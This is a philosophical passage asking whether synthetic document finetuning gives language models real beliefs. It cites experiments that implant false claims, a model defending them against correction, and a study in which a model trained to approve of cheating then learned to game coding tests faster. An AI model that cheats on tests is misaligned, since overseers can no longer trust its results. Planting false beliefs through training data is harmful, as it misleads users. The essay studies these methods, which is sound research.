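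People acquire many beliefs for no good reason and find support for them later. This counts against the sceptic's assumption that reasons have to explain how someone *acquired* a belief, even when the commitment comes from training. One of the implanted claims was that financial traders unconsciously prefer prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a finance degree should include neuroscience, the trained model recommended it and cited research by Dr Elena Marconi, a fictional researcher from the training documents. So the model has apparent reasons for the claim and gives them where they are relevant.

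The claim may not depend on those reasons. A researcher could test this by telling the model that Marconi's study was fraudulent and checking whether this weakened its commitment to the claim more than news of an unrelated fraud did. The available evidence gives some reason to doubt that it would. When the researchers pointed out facts that contradicted an implanted claim, models usually kept the claim and made vague remarks about the need for a nuanced understanding. That is poor reasoning, but it is also a recognisable way of defending a belief.

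The argument therefore shows only that someone who thinks a belief must rest on its owner's assessment of the evidence should doubt that SDF produces beliefs, and should have similar doubts about pretraining, which uses the same objective. It does not show that models believe nothing.

### Depth and belief

Jose and Stastny trained a model to approve of cheating on coding tests. The model passed the tests of belief depth, but its approval didn't stop bad behaviour from spreading once the model learned to cheat. They call such beliefs shallow. One could go further and say the model didn't have the belief at all, since what we believe normally affects what we learn from experience.

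That conclusion would be too quick, because a belief could do everything we normally expect of one and still have little control over how training adjusts the model's weights. Someone brought up to think that dancing is sinful may sincerely change her mind and still feel guilty after every party, and perhaps be a little more ready to break other rules. She believes that dancing is harmless, but the belief hasn't displaced an older association. The model's approval did influence its later training in one respect, because the model learned to cheat faster and more reliably than the original model. A believer usually learns from events by interpreting them, whereas the training algorithm takes no account of anything the model might believe when it adjusts the weights.

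A defender of the stronger conclusion can point out that a message in the training prompt did control the model's behaviour. The prompt may have made that message active during the coding tasks while the approval learned from the documents stayed stored but inactive, which would be another case of fragmentation. This can't be the whole explanation, because one of the prompts that normally prevented the bad behaviour worked unreliably on models that had already been trained on the documents. Still, the result is clearer evidence that the commitment is shallow than that it isn't a belief.

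Conversely, a belief can lack depth. If a passer-by tells you that the chemist shuts at six, you believe it, but you would drop the belief as soon as someone disagreed, and it has almost no bearing on anything else you think. People with Capgras delusion insist against all argument that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but often make no effort to find the missing person. Philosophers disagree about whether such a delusion is a belief. If it is, a belief can be robust without being general. The political opinions in *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* also generalized only partly. Training on liberal or conservative conversations had less effect the further a question was from the original subject, although it still influenced a practical task involving gender bias.

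Robustness is an especially awkward measure of belief. Slocum and colleagues count it as a success when a model keeps its false claim through four rounds of correct objections. But Helton holds that a commitment no evidence could shift would not be a belief. Complete robustness, the ideal result for someone implanting a claim, may therefore count against the view that the model believes it.

Belief depth compares implanted claims with what the model learned in pretraining, so it can show that the model treats the two alike but not that it believes either. For anyone who already accepts that models believe ordinary facts, the likeness is evidence that they believe implanted claims too. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to challenge the ordinary facts just as hard. If four rounds of argument would also make a model deny that Paris is the capital of France, then giving up an implanted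 claim under the same pressure shows little about whether the model believed it.
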